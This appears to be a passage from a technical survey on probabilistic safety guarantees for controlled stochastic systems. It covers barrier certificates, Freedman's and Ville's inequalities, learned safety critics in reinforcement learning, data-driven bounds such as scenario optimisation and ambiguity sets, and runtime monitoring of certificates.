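For 1 − x², both rows allow for an expected fall of 0.01 per step. Freedman's inequality gives a better bound than Ville's for the distance and a worse one for 1 − x², whose steps near the wall are twice as large. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames prove that Freedman's bound is at least as good as Ville's whenever λδ ≥ σ²H and λ ≤ M − 2.59δ, where λ = ρ^H h(x_0). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Freedman's bound is much better for the distance even though the first condition fails there, with λδ = 0.075 and σ²H = 0.1.

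Both bounds weaken quickly when ρ is below 1. If a controller keeps steering towards the right wall and the filter uses ρ = 0.95, Freedman's bound on hitting that wall is about 0.28, even with a sharper formula for the total variance. After a hundred steps, the condition guarantees less than 1 per cent of the original margin.

Freedman's inequality still gives more information than a worst-case analysis of the same filter. If ρ = 0.99 and h can fall by up to 1 below its expected value, the worst-case analysis guarantees only that h stays above −100. Freedman's inequality bounds the probability of every smaller violation, such as h falling to −5.

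### When no action satisfies the condition

By definition, a control barrier function has at least one allowed action at every safe state. Defining h as a distance doesn't guarantee this. Consider a drone 2 metres from a wall, flying towards it at 3 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. It needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the filter does. In continuous time, the action also doesn't appear in the condition, because thrust directly changes the drone's velocity, not its position. Subtracting the stopping distance from h fixes both problems for a drone without noise. Clark and Wang and colleagues develop stochastic conditions for systems in which the action affects h only indirectly.

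Cosner, Culbertson and Ames suggest adding a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition by some amount at a cost. The filter then always returns an action, but the original bound no longer holds. If the violation never exceeds c, Freedman's bound still applies with the smaller margin

λ = ρ^H h(x_0) − c(1 + ρ + ... + ρ^(H−1)),

provided λ is positive. The random walk needs such an allowance for h = 1 − x² and ρ = 1, because no action can prevent the expected fall of 0.01 at the centre. If nothing limits the violation, the filter provides no guarantee.

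### Filters around learning controllers

Reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and error, so an untrained controller may propose dangerous actions. A filter can correct these actions both during and after training. Cheng and co-authors used such a filter in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019). They assumed a known barrier function and an approximate model of the system. They learned what the model left out with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The controller also learned from the filter's past corrections so that it would need fewer of them.

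Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume that a model or a barrier function is given in advance. Their system learns the dynamics with a group of neural networks that predict a mean and a variance for the next state. A separate network learns the barrier function h from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. The model-predictive controller plans 25 or 40 steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again.

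The planner samples many sequences of actions and simulates each one. At every simulated step, it checks that

h(mean next state) − ρh(x) − L × (noise size) ≥ 0,

where L limits how steeply h can change and the noise size is the square root of the total predicted variance. This is stricter than the condition on E[h(next)], but it avoids averaging a neural network over the noise. When a sequence fails the check, the planner replaces its beginning with one that passed. If every sequence in the batch fails, it starts again, and after five failed attempts it enters a recovery mode. It then ignores the task and looks for actions that make the left-hand side of the check as large as possible. The probability bound does not cover these steps, because the barrier condition may be false during them.

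Freedman's inequality requires a limit on how far h can fall in one step, but Gaussian noise sets no such limit. Kaypak and colleagues add a term for the steps that exceed the limit. If h falls more than δ below its expected value in a step with probability at most ζ, the failure bound is Freedman's bound plus Hζ. A larger δ makes ζ smaller but loosens Freedman's bound, so the analyst can choose the δ that gives the lowest total.

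How long this guarantee lasts depends mainly on ρ, which Kaypak and colleagues set to 0.95. If h starts at 0.5, the learned model and safe set are correct, and every action passes the check, the failure bound for their simulated wheeled robot is about 0.005 over 60 steps, 0.33 over 80 and 0.83 over 100. Sixty steps are 1.2 seconds of driving. An episode of their path-following task lasts 1,000 steps, and the bound over a whole episode is practically 1. Setting ρ to 0.998 would lower that bound to about 0.02, but the planner would have to reject many more actions.

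## Safety value functions in reinforcement learning and what makes one a certificate

Most reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function along with the controller. The network that computes it, called a critic, estimates the total reward or cost the controller will collect from a given state. If the cost reflects danger, safety filters often treat the critic's output as a measure of risk. The barrier conditions apply to any function of the state, so a critic can be a certificate. Whether it is one depends on what it estimates and how accurate it is at every state.

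### Expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a nonnegative cost c and a budget d to the usual reward. The policy has to maximise its expected reward subject to

E( c[0] + γc[1] + γ²c[2] + ... ) ≤ d,

where c[k] is the cost at step k and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, average this constraint over the states that the policy visits, so the worst start in X_0 may exceed the budget even when the policy meets it.

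A budget on the expected number of unsafe steps can reject the safer of two policies, because the average does not distinguish many brief failures from a few long ones. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, with no discounting and a budget of 2. Under one policy, every drone clips a wall for one step, so the expected cost of 1 is within the budget even though the failure probability is 1. Under another, one drone in a thousand stays outside the corridor for 5,000 steps and the rest stay safe, so the expected cost of 5 exceeds the budget even though the failure probability is only 0.001. If every run ends at its first failure and there is no discounting, the expected cost equals the failure probability, because a failed run has a total cost of 1 and a safe run has a total cost of 0.

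### Discounted failure

*Safety Modulation* (2025) defines "safety critic" as an estimate of expected discounted cost, but other work uses the term for an estimate of failure. Let T be the step of the first failure, and let V(x) be the average of γ^T over runs from x, counting a run that never fails as 0. Then V is 1 on the unsafe set, and V(x) = γE[V(next) | x] at safe states.

V is the probability of failure over a random horizon. If each flight had an independent probability 1 − γ of ending at every step, it would still be in progress at step T with probability γ^T, and with γ = 0.99 it would last about 100 steps on average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead trains a critic to estimate the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps.

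### Worst-case reachability values

Another group of methods measures how badly a run violates the constraint at its worst moment. Let m(x) be positive at unsafe states and at most zero at safe ones. For a drone, m could be its depth inside an obstacle, counted as negative when the drone is outside. The reachability value of x is the smallest maximum of m that any choice of actions can achieve along a path starting at x. For a system without noise, a value of zero or less means some sequence of actions keeps the system safe forever.

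He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, learn a version that depends on the action too:

Q(x, u) = max{ m(x), min over actions a of Q(next, a) }.

A filter can then accept any action with Q ≤ 0 without needing a model to predict the next state. The equation has several solutions, but He et al. prove that every solution that is zero or less somewhere is a valid certificate for the system without noise. The smallest solution has the largest safe set.

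Learning algorithms may fail to converge on this equation because it has no discount. A common remedy is to use

V(x) = (1 − γ)m(x) + γ max{ m(x), min over actions of V(next) },

but the discounted value can be negative at a state that is certain to fail. Consider a system with m = −1 until an unavoidable failure, after which m stays at 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the value ten steps before the failure is about −0.005, so a filter that accepts negative values would treat the state as safe.

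With noise, the average worst value of m is a poor measure of the failure probability. If half of all flights stay at least a metre clear of the wall and the other half end half a metre inside it, the average worst value is at most −0.25, but half of the flights fail.

| Exact value | What it implies about failure |
|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost C, with cost at least 1 at unsafe states | The probability of failing within H steps is at most γ^(−H) C |
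| Discounted failure V | The probability of failing within H steps is at most γ^(−H) V, and the probability of ever failing is at least V |
| Undiscounted reachability value, no noise | If it is zero or less, some policy avoids failure forever |
| Average worst value of m, with noise | No bound without more information about the distribution of m |

### When a discounted critic is a barrier certificate

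The upper bounds in the first two rows come from the general certificate condition with α = γ and β = 0. For a nonnegative function V that is at least 1 on the unsafe set, this condition is

γE[V(next) | x] ≤ V(x) at every safe state,

and the bound becomes

failure probability ≤ γ^(−H) V(x_0).

An exact discounted failure critic meets the condition with equality, so it is a barrier certificate. It also gives the lowest bound for its value of γ, because every other function that meets the conditions lies above it. Expected discounted cost also meets the conditions if the cost is at least 1 at unsafe states, because C = c + γE[C(next)]. However, a budget of 2 on that cost gives no useful bound on a probability, since probabilities never exceed 1.

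A discount factor that works well for training may be a poor choice for certification. For the random walk from 0.25, an exact critic with γ = 0.99 has a value of about 0.45, because the walk leaves the interval after only about a hundred steps on average. The resulting bound on the probability of failure within ten steps is about 0.50, while the true probability is 0.0116. The best discount factor for this horizon is about 0.72, which lowers the bound to about 0.04.

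### What an error of 0.001 costs

A trained network meets this condition only approximately. Suppose that

γE[V(next) | x] ≤ V(x) + ε at every safe state.

Let S[k] be γ^k V(x[k]) until the first failure and constant afterwards. Its expected value starts at V(x_0) and rises by at most γ^k ε at step k. If the system fails within H steps, S ends at γ^H or more. Adding up the rises and dividing by γ^H therefore gives

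failure probability ≤ γ^(−H) [ V(x_0) + ε(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) ].

For γ = 0.99, H = 100 and V(x_0) = 0.01, the bound is 0.027 if ε is zero and about 0.20 if ε is 0.001. An error of 0.001 raises the bound this much because it can mask a failure probability of about 0.001 at every step.

For example, if a machine breaks with probability 0.001 per step and γ = 0.99, the exact critic's value for the working machine is 0.090. A network that outputs 0 for the working machine and 1 for the broken one violates the certificate condition by only 0.00099. The true probability of failure over 100 steps is 0.095. Without the error term, the network's bound would be 0, which is too low. Including the error term raises the bound to 0.17, which is sound.

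A low training loss does not bound ε, because the loss differs little between these two critics. Training usually minimises the mean squared temporal-difference error, where the error is the gap between V(x) and γV(next) on an observed step. This loss is 0.00098 for the network that predicts 0 and 0.00081 for the exact critic, which still has an error because the next state is random.

### Why a small average error is not enough

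Training averages the loss over the states in its data, but ε has to cover the worst safe state. If the violation is 0.3 at one training state in a thousand and zero at the others, the average is 0.0003. Using this average as ε in the example above would give a bound of 0.08, but ε must be at least 0.3, which gives a bound far above 1. States missing from the data may have even larger violations.

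The proof needs only a bound on the discounted sum of the expected violations at the states the policy visits from x_0 before failing, which is a weaker condition than a uniform ε. The average violation over the training data cannot replace this sum, because those data usually come from earlier policies and other starting points.

Du, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, require their critic to decrease only on average over the states visited in an episode. They prove that the system is safe under the further assumption that the critic is below a fixed threshold exactly at the states with zero failure probability, which a certificate is supposed to prove. In their quadrotor task, the boundary of the region that the critic rated safe moved closer to the obstacles during training, but the region still included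 some unsafe corners. The method still caused fewer violations during training than the three algorithms they compared it with.

### Why learned costs tend to be too low

Errors in a cost critic do not cancel out, because the policy selects actions with low predicted cost. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.10, and each estimate is independently 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 0.075 on average. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.05. The learning algorithm then uses these low values as targets for other states, so the bias can accumulate.

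Wu and colleagues measured this bias in SAC-Lag, an algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies. On two example tasks, they compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies often broke the constraint. Wu and colleagues point out that a reward critic can be far from the true values and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost critic has to be accurate because the algorithm compares its output with a fixed budget.

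*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the same problem in training on a fixed dataset. Like Wu and colleagues, it trains several cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound. Wu and colleagues calculate this bound as the average prediction plus a multiple of the standard deviation. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four predictions and describes this as a heuristic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) raises the estimates in high-cost regions by adding an artificial cost based on the agent's memory.

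These corrections make underestimates less likely but do not rule them out. If the data for the machine contain no breakdown, all the networks may estimate a failure probability close to zero. The spread of their estimates is then small, so adding a multiple of it changes little.

### A value function minus a threshold

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, consider a task with a reward of 1 per step until the system fails. Without noise, a state from which the system can stay safe forever has the value 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ = 0.99. A state from which the system must fail within k steps has a value of at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). If the system fails within ten steps from every state where failure is unavoidable, those states all have values of at most 9.6. Any threshold R above 9.6 and up to 100 then separates them from the safe states, and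 V − R is a control barrier function.

The theorem for a learned V requires the error in V to be below some ε at every state. For the ten-step example, Tan and colleagues give an ε of about 47 and call the requirement very permissive. But their formula gives 45, and at 47 no threshold meets the theorem's conditions. With the settings in their experiments, R = 50 and a decrease in V − R of at most 10 per cent per step, ε is much smaller, about 2.6.

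Tan and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics. With noise, passing the threshold no longer guarantees safety. For example, a drone that will crash on the next step with probability 0.49, and otherwise stay safe forever, has a value of at least 51, which is above the threshold of 50.

Their value function can still give a valid bound. If the reward is 1 for every step that begins in a safe state, then 1 − (1 − γ)V is the discounted failure critic. A value of 50, out of a maximum of 100, guarantees only that the probability of failing within ten steps is at most 0.55. To guarantee at most 0.01, the value must be at least 99.1, which leaves very little room for error in the network.

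Tan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and checked the barrier conditions at sampled states. The table shows averages over five training runs for three of their five settings.

| Network | Return (maximum 500) | Temporal-difference error | Share of sampled states that met the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 493 | 2.43 | 0.476 |
| Output limited to the possible range of V | 500 | 2.09 | 0.752 |
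| Standard, with extra training towards V = 0 at unsafe states | 465 | 0.958 | 0.603 |

The standard network's policy balanced the pole almost perfectly, but its value function met the conditions at fewer than half of the sampled states. The network with the lowest training error did not have the highest share of valid states. The best results came from combining the limited output with the extra training. The share of valid states is a useful diagnostic, but even a share of 1 would confirm the conditions only at the sampled states.

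### Value functions for policies that succeed with probability one

Certain value functions encode certificates for random systems as well. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove this for policies that meet their requirement with probability one. In the simplest case, the system has to keep returning to a target G, and the reward is 1 for every step in G. The certificate is

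W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(x).

Outside G the system receives no reward, but each step brings future rewards one step closer, so V rises on average and W falls. W is roughly a discounted count of the steps left. For a drone that lands after exactly seven steps and stays on the pad, W is 6.8 at the start and 5.9 one step later when γ = 0.99.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the policy:

- The system starts in a set I that it never leaves.
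- It reaches the target with probability one from every state in I.
- A single number bounds the expected time to reach the target from all states of I outside it.

Together with these assumptions, the rewards for G guarantee that W falls by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target. Abate and colleagues extend the result to any requirement that a finite automaton can track over an infinite run, such as "reach area b and never enter a hole". One version of the reward requires knowing which regions the policy never leaves, while the other requires only the specification but discounts future rewards only at states with a nonzero reward.

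The restriction to probability one excludes most systems for which failure probabilities are useful. If the drone has even a small chance of crashing, the set I has to include the crashed state, from which the drone can never reach the pad. The assumptions then fail, so W gives no probability bound such as 0.99.

Abate and colleagues tested the theorems on a 20 by 20 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight specifications, they took a policy that succeeds with probability 1 and another that succeeds with lower probability, and calculated their value functions exactly by solving linear equations. All the certificates for the first group of policies passed the check, and all those for the second failed. The model checker PRISM gave a success probability of 0.83 for one of the policies whose certificate failed.

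If W passes the check at every state of I, the guarantee holds even if nobody has verified the theorem's assumptions about the policy. The same kind of verifier that checks networks trained directly as certificates can therefore check a learned V as a candidate. However, Abate and colleagues (2026) used an exact V in their experiments and leave open how estimation errors would affect the certificate and how to correct them.

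### Reach-avoid probability certificates

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, allow success probabilities below one. They call a function a reach-avoid probability certificate if it never exceeds the true probability of reaching the target safely. The discounted reach-avoid condition provides one such function. It is the average of γ^T over all runs, where T here is the arrival step and unsuccessful runs count as 0. But this value is hard to learn because the network receives no signal until a run reaches the target.

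Their alternative gives the network a signal at every state. They set V to −M on the target and to M on the unsafe set, for some positive number M, and require

V(x) = min{ g(x), γE[V(next) | x] }

at the other states. The function g is positive and can, for example, grow with the distance to the target. Wherever V is negative, the system succeeds with probability at least −V/M.

The proof reduces to the earlier condition. Let L = −V/M where V is negative, and L = 0 elsewhere. Then L is 1 on the target and 0 on the unsafe set. Wherever L is positive, V equals γE[V(next)], so L ≤ γE[L(next)]. L therefore meets the requirements for a discounted reach-avoid certificate.

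The new bound is never tighter than the exact discounted value, because it counts a failure as −1 instead of 0. If a drone lands on the next step with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1, the new lower bound on its success probability is 0.8γ, while the discounted value is 0.9γ.

Pan and colleagues correct for the discount on late arrivals by dividing the bound by φ, the average of γ^T over successful runs. They treat the result as an estimate, not a certified bound. With exact values it would still be a valid lower bound on the success probability, because φ times that probability equals the exact discounted value, which is at least L. In practice, a network learns φ from successful runs, and if it underestimates φ, the estimate can exceed the true probability. Dividing by a small φ also magnifies any error in V.

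The new equation made learning much easier in simulated robot tasks with 10 per cent noise on the actions. With equal training and the correction by φ in both cases, the share of runs that reached the target rose from 0.32 to 0.94 for a hopping robot and from 0.44 to 0.80 for a running one. These are simulated success rates, not certified probabilities. The required probability p also worked more like a tuning parameter than a guaranteed level. For the hopping robot, Pan and colleagues obtained high success rates for every p from 0.1 to 0.7, while values from 0.8 to 1 increased the cost sharply and improved the success rate only slightly.

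### A critic for the long run

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, object that reachability values and barrier functions do not directly correspond to a safety probability. Since the safety probability over an infinite horizon is usually zero, they learn how fast it decays as the horizon grows. Their method looks for a nonnegative function φ, different from Pan and colleagues' φ, that is zero on the unsafe set and satisfies

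E[φ(next) | x] = ρφ(x)

at safe states, with the largest possible ρ. Under conditions that hold for many systems, the probability of staying safe for k steps approaches a constant times φ(x)ρ^k. The number ρ then measures the safety of the policy, and φ compares the safety of different states.

For the random walk, ρ is the survival factor of about 0.989 per step used earlier. The long-run formula is inaccurate over short horizons. Starting from 0.25, it gives an impossible safety probability of about 1.06 over ten steps. But an exact φ also meets the barrier condition for discrete-time filters, so the safety probability over H steps is at least ρ^H φ(x_0) divided by the maximum of φ. This bound guarantees about 0.83 over ten steps, slightly less than x² does. Over 94 steps, where x² gives no information, it still guarantees about 0.33, and the true value is roughly 0.4. As with the other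 critics, a learned φ gives this guarantee only if a separate check confirms the condition, as an inequality rather than an equality.

### How well learned critics are calibrated

A predictor of failure is calibrated if about one in ten runs fails when it predicts a probability of 0.1, and similarly for every other prediction. Calibration is weaker than a bound that holds at every state. If 5 per cent of runs fail, a predictor that always outputs 0.05 is calibrated, even if every failure starts from the same small region of X_0.

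Learned predictors often lack even this property. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tests predictors of whether camera-controlled systems will stay safe, on a cart-pole system and two kinds of car. Before calibration, the predictors were commonly overconfident in the outcome they rated more likely. Calibrating their outputs on separate data consistently reduced this overconfidence, even for predictions far ahead.

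Rare failures make calibration harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* stores safe and unsafe experience separately, so that the critic keeps training on old failures as the policy improves and is less likely to forget them. This can distort the predicted probabilities. If 1 per cent of runs fail but half of the training examples are failures, a standard classifier will predict 0.5 for a state whose true failure probability is 0.01, unless the designers correct for the changed proportions.

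The chosen thresholds also suggest that the outputs are scores, not probabilities. *SEVI* (2026) lets a recovery policy take over when the risk level exceeds 0.44 in one robot task, 0.61 in another and 0.65 in a third, with each threshold set using 50 successful and 50 failed runs of that task. A 65 per cent chance of failure would be too high for a safety limit, but a score of 0.65 can still separate successful runs from failed ones.

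*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) reports an even larger difference for a robot that pours rice. The designers wanted their filter to miss at most about 12 per cent of the action sequences that lead to a spill. To do this, the filter had to reject any action with a predicted failure probability of at least 0.02 when the controller had only a colour camera, and at least 0.24 when it had additional sensors. Roughly one spill in eight in the camera-only controller's calibration runs therefore had a predicted probability of 0.02 or less. In tests with a filled bottle, both filters missed spills at close to the intended rate. Unlike the raw predictions, these thresholds have a statistical guarantee, but it holds only on average and only if new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs.

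## Guarantees from data when the noise or the dynamics are unknown

The certificates described so far are proofs about a model, which consists of the dynamics function F, the policy and the noise distribution. An engineer who does not know F or the noise distribution has to use data, and a sample may be unrepresentative. A guarantee from data therefore contains two probabilities. The failure probability is the probability that the next run of the system fails, and the confidence is the probability that the collected sample leads to a true bound on the failure probability. "At most one flight in a hundred fails, with 95 per cent confidence" means that the procedure gives a false bound for at most one dataset in twenty. When the bound is false, the guarantee does not limit how far the true failure probability lies above it.

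### Plain simulation

The simplest method is to run the system n times from one initial state, either in reality or in a trusted simulator, and count the failures. If the failure probability is p, all n independent runs succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls below 0.05 once n exceeds about 3/p, because ln 20 is about 3. This gives the earlier rule of thumb that if n independent runs produce no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

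This formula does not depend on the system's dimension or dynamics. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about three million runs without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent takes 6.9 million runs. A test that allows one failure needs 4.7 million runs at the original confidence.

For the random walk between two walls, simulation gives a tighter bound than a grid of 100 cells. Ten thousand runs from 0.25 typically contain about 116 failures, which puts the failure probability below 0.0135 with 95 per cent confidence. The true value is 0.0116, and the best bound from the grid is 0.025.

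But this bound covers only the start at 0.25. If the tester draws starts at random from X_0, the bound applies to the failure probability averaged over X_0. A corner that makes up a thousandth of X_0 adds only 0.001 to that average, even if every run from it fails. If the tester instead tests each start on a grid separately, the number of starts grows exponentially with the dimension. Ten values for each of six coordinates give a million starts. Showing a failure probability below 0.01 at all of them, with 95 per cent confidence overall, takes about 1,700 failure-free runs from each, or 1.7 billion runs. The tester still needs an argument for the states between the grid points.

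The bound also applies only to the policy and environment that produced the runs. If the policy is updated or the wind changes, the engineer needs a new set of runs. Choosing a policy by its test results can also invalidate the guarantee. Suppose 100 policies each fail in 1 per cent of runs, and an engineer tests each one 300 times. Any given policy has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record, but the chance that at least one of them has a perfect record is over 99 per cent. An engineer who picks that policy and applies the 3/n rule will wrongly claim that its failure probability is below 0.01. To keep the confidence at 95 per cent, the engineer can test the chosen policy again on fresh runs.

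### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation replaces a condition that must hold at infinitely many points with the same condition at randomly sampled points. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, use it to find a polynomial certificate B when both the dynamics and the noise distribution are unknown. They assume they can start the system from any state and observe the next state.

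The method samples N states uniformly and runs the system for one step many times from each. The average of B over the observed next states replaces the expected value in the growth condition. Solving a convex program then gives the coefficients of B that satisfy all the sampled conditions with the largest margin. If every condition holds with a margin of at least ε, B is a valid certificate on the whole state space, with a confidence that depends on N.

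The margin ε accounts for the states between the samples. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the conditions. If a condition failed at some state, the margin would fall short of ε at every state within ε/L of it. Those states would fill a noticeable share of the space, and a large random sample would probably have included some of them.

The required number of states is the smallest N for which

sum over i from 0 to Q+2 of C(N, i) r^i (1 − r)^(N−i) ≤ δ, where r = (ε/L)^n.

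Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N, Q is the number of coefficients of B, n is the dimension of the state, and δ is the permitted probability of an unrepresentative sample. The expression for r applies to a state space scaled to a box with sides of length one. With only the first term of the sum, the formula would be (1 − r)^N ≤ δ, the rule for plain simulation. The other terms are needed because the coefficients are chosen after seeing the data.

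For polynomials of degree 4, ε/L = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Dimension | Coefficients of B | Sampled states needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 1,600 |
| 2 | 15 | about 293,000 |
| 3 | 35 | about 54 million |

Estimating the expected values also takes data. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of B(next) over M/(e²δ') observed steps from a state is within e of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ', where M is an upper bound on the variance of B(next). For the random walk with B = x², M is about 0.04. An error of e = 0.001 adds 0.01 to the failure bound over ten steps, and achieving it with δ' = 0.01 takes four million observed steps from each sampled state. The total for 1,600 states is 6.4 billion steps, compared with at most 100,000 for the ten thousand simulated runs.

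Even these numbers are probably too low. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, point out that Chebyshev's inequality applies to a function fixed in advance, but the program chooses B after seeing the samples. Applying the inequality anyway is the same mistake as trusting the test score of the best of 100 policies. The inequality also covers only one state at a time, so a guarantee for all 1,600 states would need a smaller δ' at each.

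The method also requires L, a property of the unknown system. No finite set of observations can rule out a sudden change between two sampled states, so L has to come from physics or an assumption. The certificate then covers every initial state in X_0, which plain simulation does not.

### Ambiguity sets

Engineers often know the dynamics fairly well and are uncertain only about the noise. A recorded gust is then useful at every state, because they can calculate where it would have pushed the drone from there. An ambiguity set contains all the noise distributions that are compatible with the data. If B satisfies the growth condition for every distribution in the set, the failure bound holds whenever the set contains the true distribution, so the confidence in the bound is at least the confidence that it does.

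For the random walk and B = x², only the mean and the second moment of the noise matter, because the expected rise in B in one step is 2x E(v) + E(v²). With 10,000 recorded steps, a normal approximation puts the mean within 0.0022 of zero and the second moment below 0.0103, with a joint confidence of about 95 per cent. The expected rise is then at most 0.0148, at the walls. Over ten steps, the failure bound is 0.0625 + 0.148, or about 0.21, compared with 0.1625 for known noise. A million recorded steps would lower the bound to about 0.167.

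Most of the increase comes from the mean. An undetected drift of 0.002 per step is much smaller than a typical gust, but the certificate has to allow for it at every step and at the worst state.

For functions other than x², more of the distribution matters. A common ambiguity set is the ball of distributions within Wasserstein distance r of the recorded sample. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If B changes by at most L_B per unit of distance and the noise is additive, the ball adds at most L_B r to the expected rise in B per step. When the noise has many components, the radius needed for a given confidence shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With six components, halving the radius takes roughly 64 times as much data.

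Ambiguity sets also work with finite grids, where an adversary chooses the distribution at each step, as in the distributionally robust recursion described earlier. Wu and colleagues mention such a method for switched systems and note that its grid grows rapidly with dimension.

### Sampling the disturbance instead of estimating it

Wu and colleagues (March 2026) also assume known dynamics but do not estimate the distribution first. The "PAC" in their title stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" refers to the permitted failure probability ε.

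One version of their method starts from a worst-case condition. It looks for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and satisfies

h(F(x, d)) ≥ γh(x)

for every safe state x and every disturbance d, where γ is between 0 and 1. A system that starts where h is positive then stays there forever. The method requires this only for M recorded disturbances, but still for every safe state. Each recorded disturbance therefore adds one convex constraint on the coefficients of h, and the program needs no Lipschitz constant.

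We can count the samples with the standard scenario formula. It is the sum given above with r replaced by ε, N by M, and the upper limit by the number of coefficients of h minus one. The result is the probability ε that a new disturbance breaks the condition at any safe state, and over H steps the failure probability is at most Hε. For a polynomial with five coefficients, ten steps and a failure probability of 0.05, ε is 0.005:

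| Failure bound over ten steps | Confidence | Recorded disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | about 2,300 |
| 0.05 | 99.9999% | about 4,700 |
| 0.005 | 99% | about 23,000 |

Raising the confidence so that a false bound is ten thousand times less likely only doubles the data required, while dividing the failure probability by ten requires ten times as much data.

This version suits systems whose controller pulls them back towards the centre. If x[k+1] = 0.5x[k] + d[k] and the safe set is [−1, 1], the function h = 1 − x² with γ = 0.5 satisfies the condition for every disturbance up to 0.5. The random walk has no such pull, so near the edge of any region where h is positive, every outward step leaves the region. The only solutions therefore have no safe starting states. The program always has the valid but useless solution h = 0.

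Wu and colleagues' other version uses an ordinary barrier certificate and replaces the expected value of B with its average over the recorded disturbances. B is chosen after seeing the data, so they correct for this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit pure noise. A richer family can fit more noise, so it needs a larger correction.

In the general definition that Wu and colleagues give, the bound holds with confidence 1 − δ for each starting state separately, which doesn't ensure the same confidence for all of them together. With a confidence of 95 per cent and 20 possible starting states, every dataset could in principle give a false bound for one of them. The scenario count in the table avoids this because ε there covers all safe states at once.

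### Families of models

Sometimes the form of the dynamics is known but a parameter θ is not, such as the mass of a drone's cargo. The analyst can then require the growth condition to hold for every θ in the set Θ of possible values. In a sum-of-squares program, θ becomes another variable, with a multiplier that restricts it to Θ. If the next state is affine in θ and B is convex, the expected value of B is convex in θ, so if Θ is a polytope, the analyst only needs to check its corners.

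In a version of the random walk with x[k+1] = θx[k] + v[k], θ lies between 0.9 and 1.02. The worst case for B = x² is θ = 1.02, which gives an expected next value of 1.0404x² + 0.01. If the expected value of B is allowed to grow in proportion to B, the bound on the failure probability over ten steps is 0.213 for the whole family, compared with 0.567 if only a fixed rise per step is allowed.

A single B for the whole family also covers parameters that change during the run. If θ is unknown but constant, B may depend on θ, which makes B easier to find. The guarantee is then the worst bound over Θ.

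When Θ is a confidence region estimated from data, the bound holds with the same confidence as Θ. If θ instead varies at random from one drone to the next, the probability that a drone's θ lies outside Θ must be added to the bound on the failure probability. The sum applies to a randomly chosen drone, so it can hide differences between drones. A randomly chosen drone has the same failure probability in a fleet where 1 per cent of the drones always crash and the rest never do as in a fleet where every drone crashes on 1 per cent of its flights, but the difference matters to the owner of a particular drone.

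### Testing a certificate while the system runs

None of these methods protects against changes that occur after the data were collected. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) address this by testing the certificate during operation. Their monitors need the certificate and the observed states, but no model of the deployed system.

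A single rise in B proves nothing, because a valid certificate only limits the average. The monitor therefore bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1, and before each step it chooses a stake λ using only past observations. After the step, it multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ × (change in B − allowed change).

The stake is small enough that wealth never becomes negative. If the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent. This bounds the false-alarm probability of an alarm set at 20, even if the operator checks the result after every step and stops at any time. An ordinary 5 per cent test repeated after every step would raise false alarms far more often.

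Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that starts 10 units from its target. On flat ground, the robot moves 0.01 forwards with probability 0.75 at each step and otherwise slips 0.01 backwards. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. In their scaling, a stake of one half multiplies the wealth by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a forward step, so the average factor on flat ground is exactly 1. If a hill raises the probability of slipping to 0.5, wealth typically grows by about 9.7 per cent per step and would reach 20 after about 33 steps.

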